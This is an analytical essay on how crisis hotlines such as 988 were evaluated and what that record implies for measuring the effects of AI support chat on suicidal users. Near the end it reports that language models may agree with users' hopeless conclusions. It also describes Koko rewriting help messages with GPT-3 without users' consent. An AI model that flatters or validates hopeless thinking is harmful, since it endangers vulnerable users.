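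A single year can matter this much because suicide is rare. A city of a million people with a rate of 10 per 100,000 has about 100 suicides a year, and chance alone will often move that number to anywhere between 80 and 120. If a hotline prevented 10 of them, the effect would be very hard to detect from one city's figures for one year.

Lester also noted that American cities often opened centers in response to high suicide rates. This can bias the comparison in either direction. If the city's problems are getting worse, a useful center will appear to have failed. If the city was reacting to an unusually bad year, the rate will probably drop afterward whatever the center does.

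*An analysis of the effects of suicide prevention facilities on suicide rates* (Miller, Coombs and colleagues, 1984) used counties instead of cities, comparing those that added a center between 1968 and 1973 with those that did not. It analyzed demographic groups separately and found an association with fewer suicides only among young white women. Testing many groups can produce a difference in one of them by chance, but this finding is more credible because it appeared again in different counties over a different period, and because young white women were the centers' main clients.

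An effect limited to that group could be real and still barely change the national rate, since men account for about 80% of American suicides. *The Impact of Suicide Prevention Centers on the Suicide Rate* compares Canadian provinces and also reports a preventive effect for 1994 to 1998, though a weak one.

### The fall in youth suicides after 988

A much larger test began in July 2022, when the Lifeline replaced its ten-digit number with 988. The federal government spent more than $1.5 billion expanding the Lifeline's centers and staff. In April 2026, *JAMA* published a research letter by Patel, Liu and Jena analyzing the suicides that followed the launch.

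The study described in AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) used national death records from January 1999 to December 2024 and a seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average model, which forecasts a series from its recent values, longer trend, seasonal pattern and earlier forecasting errors. The researchers fitted the model to deaths before the launch, projected it forward and compared the projection with actual deaths.

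The model predicted 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 in the two and a half years after the launch (95% confidence interval 38,924 to 40,878). There were 35,529 recorded suicides, which is 4,372 (11.0%) fewer. The Associated Press report by Shastri (2026), *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, wrongly applies the result to people aged 15 to 23.

Youth suicide fell in absolute terms, not only relative to a pessimistic forecast. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) gives the rate for this age group as about 11 per 100,000 in 2010, nearly 18 in 2022 and about 15 after the launch. The forecast cannot show why the rate fell. Its confidence interval assumes that the old pattern would have continued, so it does not account for the possibility that the trend was about to turn anyway.

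Other factors could explain why youth suicides fell after the hotline launched. In the Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, the social work professor Jonathan Singer points to the end of the pandemic and the optimism that came with it. Schools, faith communities and social media companies were also introducing prevention programs at about that time. *Is access to crisis teams associated with changes in behavioral health mortality?* describes how the launch also prompted federal and state efforts to expand mobile crisis teams and crisis stabilization services. Even if the hotline and these services together saved lives, the hotline itself may not have been responsible.

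Patel and colleagues recalculated the forecast without the pandemic years, and suicide deaths were still below it, so the fall was probably more than a return to pre-pandemic levels. Cancer deaths did not change significantly, which makes a general drop in mortality or a fault in the records unlikely. Young people's suicides did not fall in the same way in England, which already had the Samaritans and other hotlines but made no comparable change to a national line. This makes an international trend a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a cause specific to the United States.

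Adults aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, provide another comparison. Their suicides were 4.5% below the forecast. If whatever caused that gap also lowered youth suicides by the same proportion, 988 could account for the remaining 6.5 of the 11 percentage points, or about 2,600 deaths.

The choice of age group also calls for some caution. Patel told Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the researchers first examined all ages together, and that they found the larger fall when they split the data by age. Ages 15 to 34 are a sensible group to examine because people under 30 used 988 the most. But a result is weaker evidence if researchers single out the group after seeing the overall figures than if they name it beforehand.

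### How much of the fall follows hotline use

If 988 prevented these deaths, suicides should have fallen most where its use grew most. Patel and colleagues therefore compared the ten states where answered calls rose most with the ten where they rose least.

| Group | Change in monthly answered calls | Suicides compared with forecast | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–34, ten states with largest increase | 32,635 to 80,338 (+146.2%) | −18.2% | −21.1% to −15.2% |
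| Ages 15–34, ten states with smallest increase | 39,835 to 49,226 (+23.6%) | −10.6% | −13.2% to −7.9% |
| Ages 15–34, whole country | – | −11.0% | −13.1% to −8.7% |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | – | −4.5% | −7.1% to −1.8% |

Suicides fell more in the states where calls had grown more, as the researchers expected. But they also fell by 10.6% in states where calls had grown by less than a quarter. Only the difference between the two groups, 7.6 percentage points, is associated with the growth in calls.

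If the effect is proportional to the growth in calls, a line through the two groups implies that a state with no growth would still have had about 9.1% fewer suicides than forecast. By this rough calculation, the increase in calls would account for 1.9 points of the national 11.0%, or about 740 of the 4,372 deaths. This estimate could be too low, because the figures leave out texts and chats, and an easily remembered number might help people who never dial it.

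The thirty states in between do not fit the pattern well either. The ten high-growth states, which include New York, Virginia and Indiana, have about a sixth of the country's population. Even if they accounted for only a tenth of expected youth suicides, the remaining states would have to average about 10.2% below forecast to produce the national figure of 11.0%. The middle thirty would then have done no better than the ten states with the least growth in calls, whereas if deaths fell steadily as calls grew, they should have done better. This is not conclusive, because the forecasts for groups of states may not add up exactly to the national one.

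States also differ in ways unrelated to calls. The low-growth group includes the Southern states of Tennessee, Alabama, Texas, South Carolina and Mississippi, while the high-growth group includes the Northeastern states of New York, Connecticut, Rhode Island and Vermont. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, the mental health policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer says that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. Growth in calls also doesn't measure the quality of service. According to KFF, by May 2026 centers in Mississippi, a low-growth state, and Rhode Island, a high-growth state, both answered 99% of their states' calls.

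Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, reached a different conclusion by grouping states by how many of their calls their own centers had failed to answer under the old number. States with more unanswered calls had more to gain from the new funding, and after the launch their centers answered more calls and a higher share of them. Suicide mortality did not detectably fall as a result, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest reductions in the short run.

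This grouping is more convincing than one based on growth in calls, because enthusiasm for 988 after July 2022 cannot have caused a state's gap before then. But it tests only part of what 988 changed. Before the launch, a call that local centers missed could still reach a backup center, so the study mostly compares better local answering with worse, not a hotline with no hotline. It also can't detect any benefit that reached all states equally, such as one from the shorter number.

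The two studies can therefore both be correct about the deaths they counted. Youth suicides fell well below the earlier trend, and extra local capacity did not noticeably reduce suicide. The studies conflict only if one assumes that 988 prevented all 4,372 deaths, which the evidence does not support. The share that can be tied to greater use of the hotline is much smaller and may be zero.

*Lives on the Line* (Zhu, 2025), an undergraduate thesis on the 28 states that passed funding for 988 between July 2021 and December 2023, is also consistent with a small effect. Passing a funding law was associated with 4.3% more calls but no significant change in suicides. Each additional dollar of funding per resident was associated with 6.4% more calls and 0.5% fewer suicides. Overdose deaths also fell with higher funding. Zhu treats this as a further benefit of 988, but it could equally mean that states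 with generous funding were improving for other reasons.

Whether 988 could have lowered suicides by 11% also depends on how many people contacted it and how high their risk was. Suppose that 5% of Americans aged 15 to 34 contacted it in this period, about twice the estimate by Purtle and colleagues for the whole population. For a drop that large, the hotline would have to prevent every suicide among them, and without it they would have to be more than twice as likely as their peers to die by suicide. If it prevented half, they would have to be more than four times as likely. People in crisis may well be at that much risk, but many of them would have called the old number anyway, so saving them would not count as an effect of switching to 988.

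*Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation in quantitative evaluations* describes a planned study that may provide better comparisons. The study will compare states that charge a phone fee to fund 988 with states that don't, and will examine suicide attempts and emergency department visits as well as deaths. Attempts and visits are more common than deaths, so changes in them are easier to detect.

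### Applying the method to AI support chat

Population death rates cannot be used to evaluate an AI service before its release, because the service has to be in wide use before it can affect them. They are also of little help if a company releases the service to a whole country at once, because no counties are left without it for comparison. Miller and colleagues could study American centers only because some counties did not yet have one, and by 1973 nearly every metropolitan area did.

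OpenAI could still compare suicides with a forecast, but the 988 letter shows that this would prove little. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months after 988 launched. Youth suicides since then would probably also be lower than forecast, and OpenAI could claim credit on much the same grounds. The overlap complicates hotline research too. When Ueda-Ballmer surveyed adults under 50 about where they might seek mental health support, far more named generative AI than 988.

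Developers can create a usable comparison by releasing a service in stages. A hotline network could introduce an automated responder at a few centers at a time, in random order, as the national Lifeline did with ASIST training. The maker of a purpose-built app could open it to one region before another. Either approach would require recording use by place and month, and deciding before the release which age groups and outcomes to examine. Letting the most eager regions go first would recreate the problem with the 988 states.

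Even a well-planned release would reveal only large effects. Suppose that 300,000 Americans use an app in one year and that their suicide risk is four times the national average of about 15 per 100,000. At that rate, about 180 of them would die by suicide. If the app doubled their risk, it would cause another 180 deaths, adding less than 0.4% to a national total of more than 49,000. The forecast in the 988 letter had a margin of error of about 2.4% in each direction, so an app could do that much harm without visibly changing the national rate.

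## Why hotline outcomes went unmeasured, and which reasons apply to AI chat

National death rates cannot show what happened to the users of one hotline or chatbot. That requires following the users themselves, which hotlines have seldom done. According to Pew's *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026), 988 centers still lack meaningful data on what support callers received and how their mental health changed.

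Part of this gap was unavoidable, because filling it would have meant leaving people in danger or enrolling an impossibly large number of them. Existing methods could have filled the rest, but hotlines or their funders decided against using them, sometimes for good reasons. A developer of AI support chat will face the same unavoidable gaps but can choose to use those methods.

### Anonymity and lost follow-up

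Researchers often attribute the lack of outcome data to anonymity. Mahmood, Chari and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes Used for the Evaluation of Mental Health Helplines*, reviewed 18 studies and found that anonymity made long-term follow-up difficult in most cases. It also limits what experiments can measure. The protocol *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a randomized trial at the Dutch service 113 of a short online text meant to encourage people with severe suicidal thoughts to contact the helpline. The researchers could record whether someone used the link to the helpline immediately, but not whether they made contact a day later.

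A hotline's anonymity depends partly on its own policy. New Zealand's Lifeline received 51,328 calls in the year covered by *Predictors of Suicide Ideation and Attempt Planning in a Large Sample* and did not collect callers' age, gender or ethnicity, because these details could have identified someone. Talk Suicide Canada, a national line until November 2023, routinely recorded age, gender, phone numbers and transcripts, but not ethnicity. Its terms of service allowed it to share de-identified records with researchers who had ethics approval, as *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel* explains.

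A hotline that required names would probably lose some callers, and those who remained would not represent the people it serves now. Asking for permission is much less disruptive. Most of the suicidal Lifeline callers whom counselors asked were willing to hear from researchers. Interviewers for *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* then failed to reach 141 of those who had agreed, while only 42 declined.

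Losses grow as the follow-up gets longer. SAMHSA (2025) plans to survey people who use 988 and related crisis services, and assumes that 75% of the remaining respondents will drop out before each follow-up survey. If 24,000 people enroll, 6,000 would answer after three months, 1,500 after six months and 375 after a year, even with a $20 payment for each survey. Those 375 could easily differ from the 23,625 who dropped out.

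The Beijing Psychological Support Hotline has kept in touch with more of its callers by making follow-up part of the service. Its counselors tell high-risk callers when they will call back, and they schedule six calls over the next year. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that counselors reached 1,656 of 2,000 such callers at least once. Of those reached, 271 had attempted suicide and seven had died by suicide.

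These figures are incomplete. The callers nobody reached were more likely to have reported high suicidal intent, and the average follow-up lasted less than five months. Still, 163 of the 271 first attempts happened within a month of the call. That share may be too high, because counselors had lost touch with some callers by the later months. But it suggests that researchers can learn a good deal without waiting a year.

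Logged-in users of AI support chat are easier to survey again, but an email address alone is much less useful for finding out whether a user went to a hospital or died.

### Matching callers to medical records

Researchers don't need follow-up calls if they can match a hotline's callers to records that someone else already keeps. Britton, Kopacz and colleagues matched people who called the Veterans Crisis Line in 2010 to Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) records. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, the analysis included 13,444 callers, or 64% of the 21,130 whom responders had referred to care, and the researchers could see what VA care each one received over the next 180 days.

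About 91% of these veterans had used VA care before, so the method worked mainly for people already in the health system. It also missed care outside the VA, and the files recorded appointments but not whether the caller felt better.

*Behavioral Health Care Use After Initiation of Emergency Dispatches* (Britton, Bohnert and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on a larger scale. It linked records for 217,541 veterans who had contacted the line between 2017 and 2019, and examined care in the month after a responder sent emergency services. Among veterans who had used VA behavioral health care in the previous year, 85.9% received such care in that month, compared with 62.2% of the others. The Lifeline interviews left out callers like these.

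Linking callers to other records still depends on knowing who called. Public Health Post's *Answering the Call* reports that researchers studying calls from 2019 linked 599 callers who had provided their names.

Online services can also check their users against death records. MindSpot, an Australian service that offers free online mental health assessment and treatment, registered 61,611 people between 2013 and 2016. Of these, 59,033 (96%) consented to research and gave enough detail for matching, and *Circumstances of suicide after registration with a national digital mental health service* compared their details with Australia's national death index.

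The maker of a purpose-built system could ask for the same consent at registration. This would be much harder for the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, who would have to ask people who signed up for help with homework or spreadsheets to let it link their private conversations to health records. Many would reasonably refuse. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to a user's history of suicide attempts, and no way to ask for medical history safely and in compliance with federal privacy law.

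### Rare outcomes and missing control groups

Hotline outcomes are hard to measure partly because suicide is rare. This obstacle was outside the hotlines' control, and it applies to AI support chat too. Even among men who used the Hong Kong helpline for older adults, the suicide rate was 86.3 per 100,000, fewer than one in a thousand.

Suicide attempts are far more common than suicide deaths. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) followed 94,310 veterans for a year after they contacted the crisis line. The VA mailed them short messages of concern, and veterans were randomly assigned to receive messages signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran. About 7.6% of the clinician group and 7.4% of the peer group attempted suicide. The trial was large enough to detect a relative difference of about 11%, so rarity alone does not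 explain why so few hotlines count attempts. Most hotlines lack records like the VA's, which include a required system for reporting attempts.

Giving everyone the help under study also rules out a randomized comparison with people who don't get it. In this trial, the VA sent letters to all eligible callers unless they opted out, so Reger and colleagues compared these callers with veterans who had called before the program began or had given too little information to enroll. Suicide attempts were about equally common with and without letters (7.7% and 7.8%), but the pandemic began between the earlier calls and the later ones. This comparison was a weaker test than a randomized one, though it addressed the more important question of whether the letters prevent attempts at all.

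Ethics rules out a control group that gets no help, but not trials like ASIST that compare two kinds of help. *Intervention among Suicidal Men* argues that ethics also rules out before-and-after studies with follow-up when callers are acutely suicidal. That is too strong, since the Beijing hotline follows up such callers. As a safety procedure, the Lifeline interviewers also reconnected anyone with current suicide plans to the center they had first called.

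Random assignment can also be inexpensive and anonymous. OES's *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* describes a federal evaluation office's trial covering 393,789 calls in August 2023. The trial used the last four digits of 200,253 phone numbers to assign callers to either the existing recorded messages and hold music or a shorter, calmer version. The new version raised the share of calls that reached a counselor by 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.3). The trial gave 988 a randomized comparison, but its data included nothing about the conversation or how the caller felt afterward.

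### Missing callers and changing responders

Many studies excluded the callers at highest risk, usually because a counselor handling an emergency can't stop to recruit someone for research. That is a good reason not to ask during the call, but it doesn't prevent researchers from using records or recordings later. Hoffberg and colleagues suggest reviewing recorded conversations.

AI support chat transcripts include high-risk users from the first message. But when a chatbot persuades someone to call a hotline, which is perhaps the most useful thing it could do, its maker doesn't learn what happened next unless the hotline shares that information.

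Human responders also vary, which makes it hard to know what a hotline study has tested. The Veterans Crisis Line employed more than 1,000 responders in March 2025, according to GAO. In the Quebec research, suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls with responders who had at least 140 hours of experience, compared with 12.2% of calls with those who had less. A hotline's average result therefore depends on who was working during the study, and it may change as staff leave.

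A counselor can't take the same call twice, but a tester can send a language model the same message a hundred times and count the poor replies. This separates the model's inconsistency from differences between users, but only while the model and its settings stay the same. Companies also build different products on the same developer's model, so a result for one product may not apply to another.

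### Nobody had to prove a benefit

Hotlines have never had to go through trials like those a company must run before selling a new drug. Congress designated 988 as the national crisis hotline number in 2020, when no trial had compared having a hotline with not having one.

The government's targets for 988 concern access. GAO notes that SAMHSA's long-term goal for the service is to save lives, while its measurable near-term goals include sending calls to the right local center and having local centers answer more than 90% of texts and chats. GAO found that SAMHSA followed the management practices it reviewed, which were setting goals, collecting information about them and using that information, but an agency can do all of this without knowing whether callers benefit.

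Even a funder who wanted proof that a helpline works would have to decide which outcomes show it. Mahmood and colleagues found no consensus on this, and they urge policymakers to decide what they want from a helpline before investing more.

Money for research was also short. GAO lists $635.7 million for running the Lifeline network from 2021 to 2026 and a further $505.7 million for states to build capacity. The stated purposes are operations, hiring, training and technology. *988's Vital Missing Piece*, by the crisis-care company Behavioral Health Link, says that the Lifeline made follow-up calls a recommended practice in 2012 and would have required them if most centers had not lacked the money even to answer every incoming call. Putting incoming calls ahead of follow-up was a defensible funding choice.

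SAMHSA, which oversees the Lifeline, paid for the 2020 and 2021 caller interviews through a contract from Vibrant, the Lifeline's administrator, and one of the researchers worked at Vibrant. The findings may still be correct, but a critic would want independent researchers to replicate them.

Hotlines had little money for studies that might find bad outcomes. The maker of a small purpose-built app may have the same problem, but large AI companies can afford such studies and may prefer not to run them. Families have already alleged that chatbots contributed to suicides, and a company that measures harm among its users may produce evidence for future lawsuits. Saltz and Leibowicz also describe AI developers working largely in isolation, with legal sensitivity and competition limiting what they share.

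### What AI chat makes easier and harder

AI support chat removes much of the labor from hotline research. The system produces a complete transcript of every conversation, whereas silent monitors in hotline studies had to listen to calls one by one. Human services can keep transcripts too, as Talk Suicide Canada shows, but phone calls must first be recorded and transcribed. Software can also randomly assign users to different versions of the replies, whereas the OES trial could change only what callers heard before a counselor answered. A popular chatbot can gather more conversations about suicide in a day than most hotline studies did in a year.

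AI chat also makes some parts of measurement harder. A hotline call has a beginning and an end, so researchers can ask how the caller feels at both. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a cover letter may, forty messages later, mention wanting to die and then return to the letter. Nobody asked about that person's distress at the start, and it is unclear when to ask again. The person may not think of the exchange as a mental health contact, and so may ignore a survey about it.

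AI companies own their chat data, so outside researchers need their permission to study it, just as they need a hotline's permission to monitor it. An AI company has more to lose commercially than a hotline does. Frequent model updates cause the most trouble for slow studies, because the company may replace the model before a one-year follow-up ends.

| Cause | Hotlines | AI chat | What follows for validation |
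|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and lost follow-up | Partly chosen; many callers agree to contact if asked | Accounts help with surveys, less with health records | Seek consent and contact details early |
| Rare outcomes | Unavoidable for deaths; attempts are more common | Same | Don't promise fewer deaths; count attempts where records exist |
| Reluctance to withhold help | Unavoidable only for a group with no help | Same, but software can vary the replies | Randomize between kinds of help |
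| Missing high-risk callers | Often chosen | Transcripts include them up to the handoff | Report on them separately and arrange follow-up with the hotline |
| Varying responders | Unavoidable, though training helps | Repeatable until the model or settings change | Record the exact version tested |
| No demand for proof | Chosen by lawmakers and funders | Much the same for general-purpose systems | Buyers or regulators must ask for it |
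| Little research money | Chosen, under real shortages | Large companies have money but weak motives | Commit to funding and publication before results arrive |

### What the hotline record predicts

Distal evidence requires several things that hotlines lacked: a way to find users again, records of uncommon events, a fair comparison group, and funding for months of follow-up. AI support chat makes a fair comparison group easier to get and supplies many more users, but it does little about the other requirements. The shortage of distal evidence on hotlines is therefore a good reason to expect the same shortage for AI.

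Process evidence requires only the conversation and criteria for judging it. It was scarce for hotlines largely because a trained person had to listen to each call. A chatbot's maker already has the text and can have software grade it, as OpenAI has done with test conversations. The scarcity for hotlines is therefore a poor guide to AI chat, where process evidence will probably be plentiful, though companies may not publish much of it.

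Measuring proximal outcomes doesn't require medical records or a long wait, but it does require asking the user, and most of Crisis Text Line's texters did not answer its survey. Purpose-built systems should get more answers than general-purpose ones, because their users came for support and may expect questions about how they feel.

When process evidence is plentiful, services may rely on it because it is easy to collect. SAMHSA tracks call volume and waiting times partly because the phone system records them anyway, and an AI company will be tempted to rely on automated grades for the same reason. How much distal evidence AI chat produces will depend heavily on choices about how services are run. A purpose-built service that asked for consent at registration, as MindSpot did, could know within a few years how many of its users had died by suicide, which most hotlines still can't find out.

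## Which findings about human responders do not carry over to AI

A developer with no outcome data of its own might argue by analogy with hotlines: people feel less distressed after a hotline chat, our system writes similar replies, so people will feel less distressed after using our system. This argument needs five premises:

1. Hotline chat causes the drop in distress, rather than merely coming before it.
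2. The replies produce the benefit, rather than something else about reaching a hotline.
3. The system's replies resemble counselors' replies in the ways that matter.
4. The replies work as well when the user knows that no person wrote them.
5. The system doesn't cause harms that hotlines don't.

The hotline studies do not establish the first premise, because none of them compared users with similar people who made no contact. The ASIST trial gives some support to the second premise, since training the counselors improved callers' results. But the counselors spoke by phone, so the trial couldn't separate the effect of their words from the effect of their voices or of the caller's knowledge that someone was there. The remaining premises need evidence about AI.

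### What makes a human responder effective

Whether a responder is paid seems to matter little. In *Comparison of the effects of telephone suicide prevention help*, Mishara, Daigle and colleagues found no significant differences in outcomes between 90 volunteers and 39 paid staff at five Quebec centers. In their American data, volunteer centers assessed risk more often, showed more empathy and had better outcome ratings. But centers differ in more than pay, so this doesn't prove volunteers are better.

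The responder's experience matters more. In Quebec, callers' suicide risk rose less often when the responder had at least 140 hours of call experience. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, callers also kept their safety agreement in 50.1% of cases with these responders, compared with 31.1% with less experienced ones. Suicidal urgency fell in 16.8% of calls with the more experienced responders and 14.7% with the others, a much smaller difference.

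Volunteers and paid staff differ in how they handle emergencies. *Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues) analyzed reports by 132 responders on calls from people at imminent risk. The odds of sending emergency services without the caller's cooperation were 2.31 times as high for volunteers as for paid staff. If paid staff did so on 20 of 100 such calls, volunteers would do so on about 37. Responders who worked longer weekly shifts were less likely to do this and more likely to lower the risk enough that no rescue was needed.

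A language model has no equivalent of a counselor's 140 hours on the phones. It learned from far more conversations than any counselor will ever have, but learning to produce likely text is different from practicing with a supervisor and seeing how callers react. The benefit associated with 140 hours may also partly reflect who stays, because people who are bad at the work may quit before then. If so, the hours themselves would explain less of the benefit, and a model would have even less to imitate.

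Findings about the style of replies may be more likely to carry over to AI. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle sorted what 110 volunteers said in 617 calls into 20 categories. The volunteers were fairly directive overall, often steering or advising callers. Mishara and Daigle report that depressed mood fell more often when a larger share of responses were nondirective, such as reflecting the caller's feelings. Nondirective responses also went with lower suicidal urgency, but only among callers who weren't chronic users of the service, so the best style may depend on the caller.

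General-purpose models don't reliably write like trained counselors. *CARE* (2026) describes their replies as fluent and empathetic but, unlike counselors' replies, prone to generic reassurance or directive advice. The system it presents learned from complete conversations at Sahar, an Israeli suicide-prevention chat service in Hebrew and Arabic, and it suggests replies to a counselor, who decides what to send. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, cites a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content. A developer who wants to claim that a system's replies are similar to counselors' has to demonstrate it for that system.

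### Two text services at one Dutch organization

Two services that both work in writing can have little else in common. The Dutch suicide prevention service 113, for example, has run a chat service with counselors and a moderated forum where suicidal people write to each other.

The forum was the exception to the improvements that Spahn and colleagues reported. *Exploration of Benefits and Potential Harmful Effects of an Online Forum* (Mokkenstorm, Mérelle and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 of its users. Of the 49 who had visited more than once, 35% felt better and 12%, about six people, felt worse. That is too few to estimate a rate of harm, but enough to show that harm is possible on a moderated site run by specialists. Users valued the peer support and anonymity, but complained that few people replied to their posts.

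The counselor chat didn't have clearly better results than the forum. In the 526 chats that Hoffberg and colleagues describe, raters judged that 20.2% of users felt better by the end and 33.1% did not. We can't tell from these figures which service worked better, because forum users reported their own feelings, while raters judged chat users' feelings from transcripts.

Mokkenstorm and colleagues judged the forum's added value to be small, even though it had moderators and was written by people who had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves. "Text-based crisis support" covers several different treatments, so a developer can't assume that its results apply to an AI service. Those results may depend on who replies, how soon and with what training, and an AI service changes all three.

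### Comparisons between AI and crisis responders

The best-known direct comparison seems to favor AI. For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts of good or bad experiences. Five volunteers from a Toronto hotline organization each replied to every account, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2024, generated five replies per account. In the main experiment using the volunteers' replies, 247 online participants read pairs of replies, rated each reply for compassion on a five-point scale and chose the better one.

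The AI replies scored 4.08 on average and the volunteers' replies 3.47. Participants who didn't know who had written each reply chose the AI reply 74% of the time. The AI's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones, which is somewhat encouraging for a developer.

But the task was unlike a hotline conversation. Half of the accounts described happy events. The volunteers had trained to talk to callers by phone, but here they wrote a single reply to a stranger's paragraph and could not ask questions. Five people are also a small sample of crisis responders.

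In a supplementary comparison, Ovsyannikova and colleagues used replies from the best five of ten ordinary online participants. Raters found these replies no less compassionate than those of the hotline volunteers. It is more likely that the ratings don't measure what hotline training adds than that the training adds nothing that helps a person in distress. The training covers tasks such as asking about suicide and planning for safety, which rarely come up in a one-paragraph reply to someone who is not in danger.

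Newer comparisons have produced similar ratings. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 participants rated replies to people who had experienced verbal harassment. Language models' replies scored 4.95 for taking the person's perspective, against 4.23 for human experts and 4.11 for non-experts. The gap was largest for encouraging action, where the models scored 5.22 and the experts 3.61. Someone dealing with harassment may well want practical steps, but the models' higher score for encouraging action might not be an advantage on a crisis line, because Mishara and Daigle's findings suggest that more steering isn't always better for a suicidal person. *When ELIZA meets therapists* compared ChatGPT with 13 therapists on questions about couple therapy. Its 830 participants could rarely tell the two apart and generally rated ChatGPT higher.

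When clinicians set the criteria, the ranking reverses and human replies score above AI replies. *DistressBench* (2026) scored 25 models on what clinicians thought a reply to a particular person in crisis should contain. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%, while reference replies by clinicians met 98.7%. Clinicians also wrote the criteria, so 98.7% probably overstates how a tired counselor on a night shift would score. Even so, online participants asked about compassion would have no reason to mark down a warm reply that left out where to get help, whereas clinicians using a checklist would.

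Third-party ratings also can't show what happened to the recipient, because the rater is not the person who wrote the original account. A rater reads one reply with a clear head and doesn't see whether the recipient calmed down, said more, or came back the next day in the same state.

Some researchers have asked recipients how they felt. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) studied employed American adults who received emotional support after minor everyday upsets. They measured outcomes immediately afterward and warn that the findings may not last or extend to serious problems. None of these comparisons had suicidal people talk with either an AI or a crisis counselor and then report how they felt.

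### When users know that the responder is an AI

In the experiment with hotline volunteers, Ovsyannikova and colleagues told about half of the participants which replies came from AI. These participants still preferred the AI replies on average, but knowing the source cut the AI lead in compassion by more than half, from 0.83 points to 0.38. They chose the AI reply 62% of the time, compared with 74% among participants who weren't told.

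Believing that a reply came from an AI can also change how recipients react to it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarize an earlier study in which AI replies generally made people feel more heard than replies from untrained laypeople, but people felt less heard if they believed the reply came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly canceled out, and people felt equally heard by both. In another experiment, talking about one's emotions for 25 minutes had similar benefits whether participants believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person.

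*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) suggests that people discount AI empathy because they believe AI has no emotions, which makes its expressions of care less credible. This could matter a great deal in a crisis, since Crisis Text Line's ratings were so closely tied to whether texters believed that the counselor cared. Some users may find a program's kind words as comforting as a person's, but others may lose that comfort once they remember that nobody is worried about them. The studies of minor upsets can't show how many suicidal users would lose it.

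A developer can't solve this problem by hiding that the replies come from AI. The peer-support platform Koko used GPT-3, an early language model, to rewrite messages to people seeking help, without their informed consent. The Social Science Research Council notes that this caused a public outcry. An honest service should therefore rely only on results from people who knew they were reading AI replies.

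Knowing that no person is listening can also help, because people may tell a program things they would be ashamed to tell someone who could judge them. A caller who worries that a hotline will send the police has another reason to prefer a chatbot. But disclosure helps only if it leads to further support. An episode of Stephanie Hepburn's podcast CrisisTalk describes a woman who told a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving. She had a human therapist at the time but wasn't confiding in them.

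### Rescue, time limits and dependence

A hotline counselor can send an ambulance to a caller who has already attempted suicide, but a chatbot usually can't. Unless the company has arranged for people to step in, the chatbot can only try to persuade the user to get help. Saltz and Leibowicz add that clinicians accept a duty of care, with legal rules about when they must act, and that AI systems have no such duty.

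Human responders haven't always used their ability to intervene. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) summarizes two studies from before the Lifeline had a policy on imminent risk. In one, centers started a rescue in 37.9% of cases in which the caller had taken action to kill themselves just before calling. In the other, silent monitors heard 33 calls made during a suicide attempt. Responders were known to have sent emergency services in six, and the caller changed their mind in eight. In the other 19, the monitors observed nothing that reduced the danger. The Lifeline wrote its policy in response to these findings.

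On this record, the human standard is lower than a developer might assume, but crisis hotlines and AI chat still aren't equivalent. After 2007 the Lifeline could tell every center to act differently. Better instructions to a chatbot would improve only its advice, and someone in danger would still have to follow that advice.

Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that a chatbot's maker could treat it as the equivalent of a "gatekeeper" rather than an emergency service. A gatekeeper is an ordinary person trained to ask about suicide, persuade someone to accept help and refer them to it. The maker would then need to show that users reach a person who can help them, rather than that the chat itself resolves the crisis.

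Hotline conversations also end, partly because other people are waiting. The Nightline Association, which supports student-run listening services, offers its members a model policy with an optional maximum call length that can apply even to suicide calls. In its guidance, it also tells services to state whether their limits on regular callers change when the caller is suicidal. A chatbot doesn't have to end a conversation because other people are waiting. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong describes an AI that will answer at 2 a.m. and stay for as long as the user needs.

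AI support chat can continue every night for months, which could be the most valuable thing about it for someone who would otherwise be alone at that hour. But the hotline evidence comes mainly from single, limited contacts, so it provides little information about such prolonged use. Length may also affect the quality of replies, since models in *DistressBench* did worse in conversations with several turns than in single exchanges.

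Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that people who rely too much on empathic AI may come to expect unconditional support, which could weaken their relationships and reinforce harmful behavior. They present this as a risk to study, not a result of their experiments. Some people depend on hotlines too, and Crisis Text Line's most frequent suicidal texters were more likely than others to end a conversation feeling worse. But a hotline can notice a regular caller and agree on limits with them. A chatbot's maker would have to decide to look for dependence, and has a reason not to look if it earns more when people use the product more.

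### Agreement with hopeless thoughts

A good counselor accepts a caller's feelings without accepting every conclusion the caller draws from them. For example, the counselor might agree that months of pain would exhaust anyone, but not that the pain will never end. Language models can fail to make this distinction, partly because developers often train them on the preferences of users, who tend to like agreement.

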